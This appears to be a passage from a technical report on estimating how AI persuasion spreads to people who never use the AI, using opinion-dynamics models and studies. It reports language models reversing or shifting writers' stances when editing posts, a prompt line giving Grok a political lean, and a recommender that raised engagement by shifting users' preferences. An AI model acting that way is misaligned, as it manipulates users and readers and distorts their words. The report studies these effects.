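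This result is consistent with simpler estimates, which add the shift among non-users to the shift among users, because researchers measure the users at different times. Straight after the conversation, Anna has moved by 0.2, which is more than the eventual total of 0.167. Once opinions have settled, she has moved by 0.117, and the total is 1.43 times as large. Each multiplier is correct only for its own measurement, so a developer who measured Anna immediately and then multiplied by 1.43 would get 0.286, which is over 70% too high.

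Under averaging, Anna moves towards her father when he moves towards her. But if she tells him something he didn't know, he may change his mind without giving her any reason to change hers. An argument that spreads in this way could increase the total even when the users who pass it on have ordinary influence.

### Limits on whom people listen to

In both models, people can be influenced by others no matter how strongly they disagree. In bounded-confidence models, people take account of another opinion only if it lies within a fixed distance of their own, called the bound.

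Two groups independently presented bounded-confidence models in 2000, according to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007). In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone moves at the same time to the plain average of their own opinion and all others within a set distance of it. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, two people meet at random, and their opinions move towards each other if they are close enough.

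In this example, all three people hear one another, and they start at 0.3 (Anna), 0.5 (her father) and 0.7 (the colleague) with a bound of 0.25. Without the chatbot, Hegselmann and Krause's rule moves them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after one round. All three are then within the bound of one another, so they meet at 0.5 in the next round.

Now suppose the chatbot moves Anna from 0.3 to 0.2 before the conversation starts. Her father is now 0.3 away, so they ignore each other and she stays at 0.2. He and the colleague are still close enough to influence each other, and they meet at 0.6. The chatbot's 0.1 shift leaves Anna 0.3 lower than she would have been without it, and her father and the colleague 0.1 higher. The average across all three falls by only 0.033, because their increases offset most of her decrease.

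If the chatbot had moved Anna only to 0.25, she would have stayed just within reach of her father, and all three would have met at 0.486. At 0.24 she loses contact with him, and the other two settle at 0.6. The extra 0.01 of persuasion changes the effect on each non-user from −0.014 to +0.1. No developer can measure a user's shift that precisely, so a single run of this model is almost useless near such a boundary. The analyst has to run it many times across the plausible range of shifts and bounds.

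The pairwise version gives yet another result. Suppose that when two people whose opinions are within the bound talk, both move to the midpoint. Without the chatbot, if Anna and her father talk first, they both move to 0.4, which leaves the colleague at 0.7, outside the bound. If her father and the colleague talk first, they both move to 0.6, which leaves Anna at 0.3, outside the bound. Each outcome is equally likely, so on average the father ends at 0.5 and the colleague at 0.65. After the chatbot has moved Anna to 0.2, only the conversation between her father and the colleague has any effect, and both end at 0.6. The chatbot has raised the father's expected opinion by 0.1 and lowered the colleague's by 0.05.

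In bigger groups, the number of camps that survive depends on the width of the bound. Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random starting opinions. In single runs, a bound of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps and 0.25 produced consensus. Once two people in this model are too far apart to influence each other, they stay that way. Song, Fontan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence*, restate the known results that opinions stop changing after a finite number of rounds and that the surviving camps lie further apart than the bound.

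Such permanent splits depend on everyone having the same bound and changing their minds only through conversation. Simulations that mix open-minded and closed-minded people can reach consensus even when neither bound alone would produce it. In such a mixed group, a few open-minded people between Anna and her father could undo the break.

### One contact or several

Some effects of persuasion are yes-or-no actions. Anna might sign a petition for the power station, and the developer might want to know how many other people sign because of her.

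In simple contagion, each contact is a separate chance to pass the action on, as with a cold. Shirzadi and colleagues describe a common version, the independent cascade model, in which a person who has just acted gets one chance to persuade each contact. If that chance is 30% and Anna signs, her father has a 30% chance of signing and the colleague has a 0.3² = 9% chance. If the colleague had also used the chatbot and signed, the father's chance would be 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so the second user adds 21 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first.

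In threshold contagion, a person acts only when enough of their contacts have acted. Suppose Anna's father signs only if both Anna and the colleague have signed. Anna alone has no effect on him, but the two users together are certain to make him sign. An experiment that recruits users who live far apart, so that each friend knows only one of them, would find no spillover here. That design avoids contamination, but it can hide what happens when a whole circle of friends uses the same AI.

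The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to join in can change what a whole crowd does. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One of them will riot unprompted, another will riot once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who would riot after one other is replaced by someone who needs two, only the first person riots. A survey of average attitudes before the event could not have distinguished the two crowds.

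Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that people often need encouragement from several others before they do something demanding, risky or controversial. Ties between distant groups spread news quickly because people need to hear it only once, but they can fail to spread such actions because each newcomer knows only one person who has taken part. A false statistic from a chatbot might therefore reach distant groups while willingness to join a protest stays within close-knit groups of friends.

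Spillover can be proportional even when people have thresholds. In the linear threshold model that Shirzadi and colleagues describe, each person's threshold is a random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If Anna's father gives equal weight to his two contacts, he has a 50% chance of signing when one has signed and a 100% chance when both have. Averaged over many such fathers, two signers have twice the effect of one. Sharp tipping points occur when many people have similar thresholds, so the analyst needs to know how thresholds vary from person to person.

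A single model can also include both opinions and actions. *Modeling the diffusion of complex innovations as a process of opinion formation* adapts DeGroot's averaging to the spread of new technologies and practices, whose value people have to judge before they adopt them. This approach also fits a petition, since people who have never discussed nuclear power are unlikely to sign just because a friend did.

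### How well the models fit people

The Friedkin–Johnsen model has the best record with human subjects. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's point that it is the only one of these frameworks that researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments on people.

In the experiment by Friedkin and colleagues, 30 groups of four American students each discussed 15 questions about how confident a person should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a lower payoff. The students wrote down their opinions before and after each discussion. Each student also divided 100 units of influence among themselves and the other members to show whose opinions had counted. The researchers used these answers to set *W* and each person's stubbornness, then calculated the final opinions without fitting any parameters to the observed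 ones.

The correlation between the model's predicted final opinions and the actual ones was 0.87. Predicting changes in opinion is a fairer test, since people's final opinions tend to resemble their starting ones. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.81, so the predictions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how much opinions changed.

This is impressive, but it isn't a forecast, because the students reported their influence weights after the discussion, when they already knew whether they had changed their minds and whom they had ended up agreeing with. Someone who has just moved to Ben's position will naturally say that Ben influenced them. An analyst projecting the effect of a chatbot needs the weights in advance. The groups were also tiny, and the researchers arranged every discussion.

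The influence weights also changed over time. Students whose opinions had carried more weight on earlier questions became less open to influence on later ones. A matrix that fits this month's conversations may therefore be wrong by next year. If a chatbot helped Anna win several arguments in a row, she might listen less to her friends afterwards and have more influence over them. A model with fixed weights would not include this change.

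In most tests of DeGroot's model, people guess a fact. Each participant gets a private clue, then sees other people's guesses and revises their own. The usual alternative model is Bayesian learning, in which people work out what each guess implies about the clues behind it and avoid counting the same clue twice. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran such an experiment with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 Mexican students. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, and that simple averaging described the rest.

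Other laboratory results are mixed. *Learning in Networks*, an experiment on large networks, found that a network with a few highly connected celebrities was more likely to hold on to a wrong consensus, and that one divided into communities was more likely to keep diverse beliefs. Averaging predicts both results. Grimm and Mengel (2018), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, found that DeGroot's model fitted more individual decisions than the Bayesian one, but each model correctly predicted only about 25% to 30% of the beliefs that groups agreed on. Participants partly discounted information that had reached their neighbours from the same source, which averaging doesn't allow for. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz found that neither model matched their data, even after adjusting for random errors and for people giving extra weight to their own views.

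Discounting matters when many people use the same chatbot. If Anna's father hears one argument from three relatives, he may treat it as three independent opinions, or he may realize that they all asked the same system. If he realizes this, adding up the relatives' separate influences would overstate the spillover. But people can discount a shared source only if they know about it, and relatives don't always mention where an argument came from.

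Averaging models fit like-minded groups especially poorly, because a weighted average can never take anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already in the group. Yet in the television experiment by Druckman and colleagues, people who only talked with fellow party members moved about twice as far as people who only watched the broadcast. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), describes a British experiment in which opinions also became more extreme after people with the same politics discussed immigration online. One explanation is that members bring different arguments for the same side, so each hears new reasons to go further. Both DeGroot's and Friedkin and Johnsen's models may therefore underestimate the spread from a chatbot whose users mostly talk to people who agree with them.

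Evidence for a fixed bound is weaker. Starnini and colleagues discuss an experiment on revising opinions in which people most often kept their own. Whether they changed them depended on differences in confidence, not on the distance between opinions. In another experiment, on redistributing wealth, people converged more with peers to whom they felt close. Influence may also fade gradually as opinions get further apart. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* reports that advice had less influence the further it was from people's initial beliefs. A sharp cut-off is therefore at best a rough approximation, and the large, sudden jumps in the three-person example partly result from it.

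Repulsion, in which hearing an opponent makes people move further away, seems to be uncommon. In one experiment that Starnini and colleagues describe, people more often moved towards the opinions they saw than away from them, and a follow-up found only weak signs of repulsion when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference. Spillover against the push can occur without repulsion. In the bounded-confidence example, Anna only has to stop holding her father back from the colleague's position.

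The most relevant evidence for thresholds comes from a Twitter experiment in which researchers used bots to control how many sources exposed users to a hashtag. A threshold model explained adoption better than a model in which each exposure had an independent effect. Laboratory studies of conformity have produced conflicting results on whether each additional person has more or less effect than the one before. Starnini and colleagues note that the studies finding a diminishing effect tend to involve people without strong prior opinions. A chatbot might therefore spread a new idea by simple contagion but have to overcome thresholds to change an existing opinion.

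National surveys provide a final check on these projections. Starnini and colleagues report that opinion distributions in Europe vary less from year to year than between countries or topics, even though individuals often change their answers. On political questions, the distributions often have five peaks and are rarely close to consensus or complete polarization. If a projection ends with a whole country at 0.90, or split into two separate groups, the model has almost certainly run for too long or left out something important.

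### Estimating the numbers

Chuang and Rogers (2023) point out in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* that researchers have rarely checked the exact formulas of opinion models against data. So a developer can't assume that a model comes with reliable settings just because it has been studied for a long time. The model needs at least four inputs: who talks to whom, how much weight people give one another's opinions, how stubborn they are, and how long a round lasts.

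Users can name the people they discuss a topic with and divide 100 units of influence among them, as the students did. It is better to ask them before the experiment than after. Ordinary opinion surveys don't help much here because, as Starnini and colleagues note, even those that follow the same people over time usually record nothing about whom the respondents know.

Stubbornness is easiest to estimate from an experiment that recruits users with their friends. The analyst chooses the value of λ for which the model reproduces the friends' measured shift. In the chain of three, with everyone listening equally to the people they know, the father's settled shift as a share of Anna's is

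*share* = ½(1 − λ) ÷ [1 − ½(1 − λ)²]

In the Ugandan villages, viewers' friends and family moved about 6% as much as the viewers did. To reproduce that share in the chain, λ has to be about 0.88, and the colleague would then move only 0.7% as much as Anna. But the true share in Uganda could have been as high as a third, which would put λ at about 0.44 and the colleague's shift at 19% of Anna's. Between these two cases, the father's shift differs by a factor of about 6 and the colleague's by a factor of about 26. Each further step through the network multiplies the uncertainty again.

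The analyst chose λ to match the friends' average shift, so a good fit to that shift doesn't show that the model is right. Starnini and colleagues distinguish calibration, which means estimating a model's settings from data, from validation, which means testing its predictions. A developer could calibrate on the friends and then survey some of the friends' own contacts, whose answers weren't used in the fitting. If the model predicts that the colleague moves a tenth as far as the father, but the colleague actually moves half as far, the model needs changing. The test needs a large sample because the shifts two steps away are so small.

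Sometimes the only data are yes-or-no answers, such as votes or posts for and against the power station. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check whether any Friedkin–Johnsen model with given starting opinions and stubbornness could have produced a sequence of such answers, up to a small error. Failing this check is more informative than passing it, which is easy because many different settings can produce the same answers.

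Each round of the model has to stand for some length of time, and no single length fits all three people if Anna sees her father every week but he discusses politics with the colleague once a month. In DeGroot's model, the one-off push on Anna hasn't reached the colleague after one round, and after two his opinion has shifted by only half of its eventual 0.05. A developer who wants to know the effect over three months should stop the model after three months' worth of conversations rather than use the values it eventually settles on.

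### Choosing a model

For most opinions that people can hold to different degrees, the Friedkin–Johnsen model is the sensible first choice. It has the most experimental support, it allows for lasting disagreement, and an analyst can calculate total influence from it directly. DeGroot's model is better used to check long-run projections, for cases where people keep talking about an issue and gradually forget their initial opinions. It shouldn't be the main forecast for a chatbot that people consult every week, because it always predicts complete conversion.

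A bounded-confidence model is worth trying when the topic is divisive or when the AI moves some users a long way. Its exact numbers deserve little trust, but it can reveal a danger that averaging models exclude, which is that an AI could stop people from moderating each other's opinions as they used to. If a plausible bound reverses the direction of the spillover, the developer should test pairs of friends who start far apart separately from pairs who start close together, because opposite effects in the two groups could average to near zero.

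Signing, voting and sharing a post can be modeled as either simple or threshold contagion. To choose between the two, researchers can compare people who have one friend using the AI with people who have two or three, provided that a lottery decided which friends got it. Under simple contagion, each extra friend raises the chance that a person acts by a little less than the one before. If the second friend raises it by much more than the first, the analyst needs a threshold model.

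## Models that place AI inside the social network

The opinion models described so far include only people in the network, and they represent AI as a push on a user's opinion or as an adviser with a fixed position. In some newer models, AI has its own place in the network. It can change the messages people send each other, be another source they consult, or learn from their opinions and feed a summary back to them. The AI's place affects whose opinions change first, and therefore whose opinions a developer needs to measure.

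### What editing does to a post

Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve posts or turn arguments into new posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five classifiers per topic then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The classifiers' combined result matched the known stance of about 87% of the original posts and 90% of the arguments.

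In one example, a writer joked that wanting a better world "makes me ugly" and added a feminist hashtag. The post scored 0.704, which rose to 0.965 after the model Llama 3.1 edited it to call the writer "unapologetically beautiful" for speaking up for equality. Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted existing posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics, all but atheism. The other models mostly shifted posts in the same direction.

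Sometimes a model reversed the writer's stance. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Gemma, from against to in favour | Gemma, from in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, from against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, from in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
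| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

The main analysis left these reversals out, because few people would publish a post that contradicts them. Including them led to the same conclusions.

The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. The scores measure the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.97 may mean that the text has become clearer without becoming more extreme. AI editing also tends to make posts more cheerful, which could raise the scores even if the opinion hasn't changed. Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test how human readers respond to the edits, so a bias of 0.02 on this scale doesn't necessarily mean that readers see an opinion 0.02 higher.

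A developer can't reliably predict a model's editing bias by asking for its opinion, because the models' stated opinions and their editing biases had a correlation of only 0.41. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favourable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

### The invisible neighbour

To project what such edits do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues add one step to the Friedkin–Johnsen model:

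*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = λ*ᵢxᵢ*(0) + (1 − λ*ᵢ*) × Σ*ⱼ Wᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*(*t*))

The function *f* represents how the AI changes an opinion when it edits a post. Person *i* responds to *f*(*xⱼ*), the opinion in the edited post, rather than to *xⱼ*, the opinion that person *j* holds.

In the earlier chain of Anna, her father and his colleague, everyone starts at 0.50, has a stubbornness of 0.5, and listens equally to the people they know. If a tool adds 0.10 to every opinion Anna writes, her father is at 0.525 after one round, and Anna is still at 0.50. Once opinions settle, he is at 0.533, and Anna and the colleague are both at 0.517. Anna's own opinion changes only because her father's new opinion influences her in return.

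A chatbot that raised Anna's own starting opinion by 0.20 would have the same effect on the father and the colleague, but Anna would end up 0.117 higher instead of 0.017. A penalty based on her opinion would therefore be only a seventh as large for the editing tool as for the chatbot, even though the spillover is the same. To catch this, the developer has to compare the text before and after editing and measure the readers' opinions.

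For their mathematical results, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that the AI pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point:

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

Here *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives editing, and ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra contact who always holds the opinion ν, which the researchers call an "invisible neighbor". The one-off bias is the average shift from editing everyone's starting opinion once, or (1 − *m*) times the gap between ν and the population's average starting opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the eventual shift in the population's average is

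*final shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]*

Suppose a population's average opinion is 0.50, the AI's fixed point is 0.70, and editing preserves 90% of each opinion. The one-off bias is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If stubbornness is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07) = 1.89, and the final shift is 0.038.

The shift builds up over several rounds. In the first, readers put a weight of 0.7 on what they read, so the average opinion rises by 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. They then write from their changed opinions, the AI edits those posts too, and the total rise reaches 0.023. Each increase is 63% of the one before (0.7 × 0.9), so the total approaches 0.038.

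If stubbornness is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.4 ÷ 0.64 = 0.625, and the one-off bias of 0.02 shrinks to 0.0125. The multiplier exceeds 1 only when *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which means stubbornness must be below about 0.47 if 90% of each opinion survives.

The proof assumes that the AI edits every message in the same way. It also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, meaning that the weights other people place on each person add up to the same total. The chain of three does not meet the last condition, because two people listen to the father and only one listens to Anna.

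### Where the amplification comes from

The AI amplifies a change in opinion because it edits every message in every round. When users have average influence, conversation on its own only redistributes a change, as shown earlier. If the AI edited posts in the first round only, the shift of 0.014 would fade to zero as people returned to their starting opinions. The multiplier therefore doesn't apply to someone who tries the tool once, and an analyst who uses it needs to know how regularly people use the tool.

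Developers should compare tools by their final shifts, because a large multiplier doesn't mean that a tool is especially harmful. If the AI kept only half of each opinion, with the same fixed point of 0.70, the one-off bias would be 0.10 and the multiplier only 1.08. The final shift would be 0.108, nearly three times as large as with the gentler tool.

The formula's weakest input is stubbornness. Matching the chain of three to the Ugandan film experiment gave a best estimate of about 0.88, with about 0.44 also plausible. If 90% of each opinion survives, the higher value gives a multiplier of 0.13, which would turn the one-off bias of 0.02 into a final shift of 0.003. The lower value gives a multiplier of 1.13 and a final shift of 0.023. Films in villages are a rough guide to posts on social media, but on these estimates amplification is far from certain.

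### The Twitter simulation

The mathematical result covers only populations in which everyone uses the AI. To study partial use, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of 81,306 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links. They chose some of the accounts at random and applied Gemma's measured biases to every post from those accounts only. They invented the users' starting opinions and stubbornness for the simulation.

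In simulations where 60% of people used the AI tool on the topic of abortion, the long-run average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. The average settled, although some individuals' opinions kept changing.

The 8.9 ratio is the highest across a range of settings, so it shouldn't be treated as typical. In the simpler formula, a multiplier that large requires stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, however gentle the editing. At that level, people would keep almost none of their original views.

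The simulation included non-users, but the results cover only the population as a whole. In the model, using the tool doesn't directly change the user's own opinion. If users are a random sample of a large network, they and non-users read about the same mix of edited and unedited posts, so their opinions should shift by about the same amount. With 60% users and the numbers from the worked example, both groups would move by about 0.025.

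An ordinary A/B test would therefore measure a direct effect of almost zero, so editing is an especially strong reason to randomize whole clusters, or to survey the readers of users who were randomly given or denied access.

### Grok's explanations of posts

AI can also mediate between people by explaining a post to its reader. X has an "Explain this post" button that readers can use to get background from Grok on someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature with X's published prompt and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Each answer contained three claims, and another AI model classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

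For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated answers about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

They traced most of this gap to one of the four guidelines in X's prompt, which called for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that guideline, the bias was too small to distinguish from zero. A single line of instructions can therefore create a political lean, so a developer should repeat the measurement whenever the prompt changes. Grok also leaned the opposite way from Gemma, which edited posts in favour of abortion, so one product's bias can't be used to estimate another's.

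The audit covered one topic, using posts from 2016. It also measured Grok's answers, not their effect on readers. To project that effect, an analyst would have to change the model slightly. In the equation above, every reader of a post sees the same altered version, but only people who press the button see Grok's explanation. Those people are the users, and the non-users are the people they later talk to.

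### AI as one more source

A chatbot that people consult directly is better modeled as an extra member of the network. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) presents an early model of this kind. It adds an AI whose opinion never changes to Hegselmann and Krause's bounded-confidence model, in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. Some of the simulated people never used the AI, some listened to both the AI and other people, and the rest adopted the AI's opinion.

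In Li and colleagues' model, AI can influence non-users because the people who rely on it completely repeat its opinion in every round, and anyone within range takes that opinion into account. Li and colleagues ran 7,986 combinations of settings 100 times each. Of the settings, only the AI's position correlated significantly with the direction in which opinions moved. When more people relied completely on the AI, non-users formed fewer camps, but their opinions were more spread out.

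This model is unusual because it reports results for non-users separately. But the results are mainly correlations across invented settings, so they don't show how much one user's reliance on AI changes a non-user's opinion. The model also gives the AI as much authority as a person connected to everyone, but the study didn't measure how much weight people give it.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used language models instead of formulas to simulate people. In 50,000 group discussions, these simulated people rated 50 controversial statements on a five-point scale, exchanged reasons and rated the statements again over seven rounds. In most conditions, they also consulted an AI, which the researchers told to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The researchers also varied what information the AI had about each person.

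In mixed groups, an AI that disagreed with the person but had no information about them changed the final average rating by 0.123 points compared with discussions without AI. When the AI had a profile of the person, the change was 0.211 points, or about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neutral AI without personal information changed ratings by 0.069 points in mixed groups and 0.123 in groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another towards extremes and that a neutral AI interrupts this.

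Part of that difference could be noise. The researchers averaged the size of the changes regardless of direction, so random variation alone produces a figure above zero. The groups of similar people had four members and the mixed groups had seven, which could make the smaller groups' averages more variable. The researchers present their conclusions as hypotheses, which is appropriate for a study without human participants. The simulation doesn't estimate spillover to non-users, because everyone in the discussions with AI consulted it.

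### AI that learns from the population

The models described so far give AI a fixed opinion or a fixed way of editing, but developers retrain AI on text that people write, including people whom earlier versions have influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback to DeGroot's averaging model. In each round, the AI combines its previous output with a weighted average of people's current beliefs. People then combine the AI's output with what they hear from others, and some people can rely on it more than others.

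Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone, including people who never use the AI, eventually reaches the same belief if at least one person relies on it, nobody relies on it completely, and everyone can influence everyone else directly or through others. The AI influences non-users because they keep listening to people who use it.

In an invented example, Anna starts at 0.70, and her father and his colleague start at 0.50. Without AI, the influence matrix from the DeGroot example would bring all three to 0.55. In a second version, only Anna consults an AI. She gives it a weight of 0.1, and it learns only from her. Its first output matches her starting opinion, and it then keeps 90% of its previous output in each round. All three now end up at 0.583. The AI introduces no new opinion, but its output keeps pulling Anna toward her original view, which gives that view more influence over the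 two people who never use the AI.

The same thing could happen if a company trained its chatbot mainly on conversations with its users. Users' opinions would gain influence over non-users even if every answer summarized the training data accurately. To detect this, a developer would have to check whose opinions are in the training data, as well as whether the answers lean one way.

Acemoglu and colleagues also ask whether a developer could choose training weights that make the final belief more accurate. They consider a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group, and either group may rely very little on the AI. They prove that if the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights improves accuracy for every combination of reliance and segregation they consider. A developer therefore can't assume that weights chosen to suit heavy users will also be good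 for people who hardly use the AI.

These results are all mathematical, and the paper doesn't test them on data. Like DeGroot's model, they leave out stubbornness, and stubborn non-users wouldn't fully join the consensus. The proof is best read as a warning that non-users may be affected, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect over a few months.

### AI agents among the people

Some accounts on a social network may be AI agents, which can adopt a position and pass it on. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares people with AI agents on how much encouragement from friends they need before they support a policy or switch to a new messaging app. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash the demographic details of nearly 300 people per experiment and presented the models with the same choices.

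The AI agents generally had lower thresholds than people. When people chose between carbon capture and storage policies, the share of friends who supported each policy accounted for 12.8% of the total importance of the policy's features, compared with 51.4% for GPT-3.5 and 32.4% for Gemini.

Hitz and colleagues then simulated adoption on 18 real social networks. They replaced 20% of the people with GPT agents and had a random 1% of accounts adopt at the start. Policies received 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and the messaging apps spread 2.22 times as widely.

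These figures count people and AI agents together, so they don't show how many more people adopted. Suppose 50% of people would support a policy in either network, but 85% of the AI agents do. Overall support in the mixed network would be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 85 = 57%, which is 1.14 times the all-human figure, without any more people being persuaded. Hitz and colleagues' simulation may well have produced some spillover to people, but we can't tell from the combined total. The two models are also now very old, and newer ones may respond differently to social pressure.

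### Persuasion among AI agents

A few studies simulate networks made up only of AI agents. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations on networks of 18 to 42 agents. Either one agent tried to persuade the others to support a policy, or two agents argued for opposite sides. The rest could comment, repost and change their stances. The researchers measured each agent's stance after every round and recorded whose posts it had seen.

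When two persuaders competed, each post an agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 towards that persuader on a 0-to-1 scale. The association was usually weaker for posts that reached an agent through others, and was sometimes indistinguishable from zero. With only one persuader, both associations were close to zero and inconsistent. The researchers didn't randomize who saw what, so even the clearer results may not be purely causal.

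The agents rarely said that their opinions had changed, explicitly reversing their position in only 0.18% of messages and softening it in 12.4%. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, people's posts were also a poor guide to changes in their beliefs. The similarity is suggestive, but the network study didn't compare its agents with people.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, give a strong reason not to treat the two as interchangeable. They fitted standard opinion models to discussions among 30 AI agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control. The agents gave almost no weight to their starting opinions, even though the prompts kept reminding them. They drifted towards an opinion that depended on the topic and the underlying language model. Adding this drift to the opinion models reduced their error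 in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%.

People are more stubborn than these AI agents. An analyst who used the agents to estimate human stubbornness would get a value near zero, where the editing multiplier is largest. Probine and colleagues advise against replacing human populations with AI ones without a separate check. Their result also casts some doubt on Grisold and Schneider's simulation, which used newer models from two of the same families to represent people.

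### Getting a separate figure for non-users

A penalty needs to know how far non-users move, but only one of these models reports them separately.

| Source | Place of the AI | Type of evidence | Separate results for non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Between people | Bias measured, multiplier proved, spread simulated | No, only the population average |
| Li and colleagues | Extra source | Simulated | Yes, but mainly as correlations |
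| Grisold and Schneider | Extra source | Simulated, with AI playing people | No, everyone consults the AI |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Learns from the population | Proved | No, everyone reaches the same belief |
| Hitz and colleagues | Members of the network | Thresholds measured, spread simulated | No, people and AI agents counted together |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | All members | Measured in simulated networks | No people involved |
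| Probine and colleagues | All members | Measured in simulated networks | No people involved |

Developers can calculate the missing figure by running the simulation with and without the AI, keeping the network, starting opinions and random numbers the same, and averaging the difference in opinions across non-users only. For an editing tool, they would use the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues. For a chatbot that people consult directly, the Friedkin–Johnsen model with the chatbot added as a contact is a better choice. A product that does both needs both models in the same simulation, because a user the chatbot has persuaded may then ask it to edit her posts.

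The simulation should also account for friends often using the same products. Suppose that 60% of people use the editing tool from the worked example, but only 40% of non-users' contacts do. If all ties are mutual and everyone has the same number of ties, about 73% of users' contacts must be users. With a stubbornness of 0.3, users' opinions end up 0.026 higher and non-users' opinions 0.021 higher, compared with about 0.025 for both when use is random. The average shift across the population hardly changes, from 0.025 to 0.024, but applying that average to non-users would overstate their shift by about 15%.

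## Writing a penalty that counts people the system never observes

A side-effect penalty needs a number for each person it covers, but the company behind Anna's chatbot has no record of her father. Published penalties either predict changes in people whose behaviour the system logs or measure changes in simulated worlds small enough to observe completely. Neither kind covers him on its own, but a developer can combine parts of both with an opinion model or an experiment.

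### A penalty for recommenders

The closest published method is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement can score well by changing what its users like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The researchers wanted developers to be able to predict these changes before releasing a recommender, and to train it not to cause them.

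The researchers start with logs of what an existing recommender offered each user and what the user picked. They train a model on these logs to estimate the user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume that the more a user values an item, the more likely she is to pick it. To test a new recommender, they let it make offers to simulated users, use the model to predict the users' choices, add those choices to the history and repeat.

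The method also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues don't try to say how preferences ought to develop. They name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and penalize departures from them. In one safe shift, preferences stay where they started. In the other, they change as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

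*distance = total value of the chosen items to the user as she now is − their total value to her under the safe shift*

If months of recommendations lead Anna to value a video about reactors at 0.8, and she would otherwise have valued it at 0.5, that video adds 0.3. But if the recommender also changed her view of immigration and she picked no videos about immigration, that change adds nothing. The measure therefore works better for tastes in content than for political opinions, which matter even when people aren't watching videos about them.

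Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which created an incentive for the recommender to push users towards those preferences. The table shows the value of the chosen items under three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Users' starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
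|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender gave people items that their earlier selves would have found worthless. The penalty fixed that, but engagement fell by about 30%, a large loss for a company that earns money from engagement.

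Those recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real developer would have to train on the learned model of users, and the penalty still worked when the researchers did this. But the learned model overestimated the recommender without a penalty, giving it a combined total of 7.17 on the three scores when the true total was 3.36.

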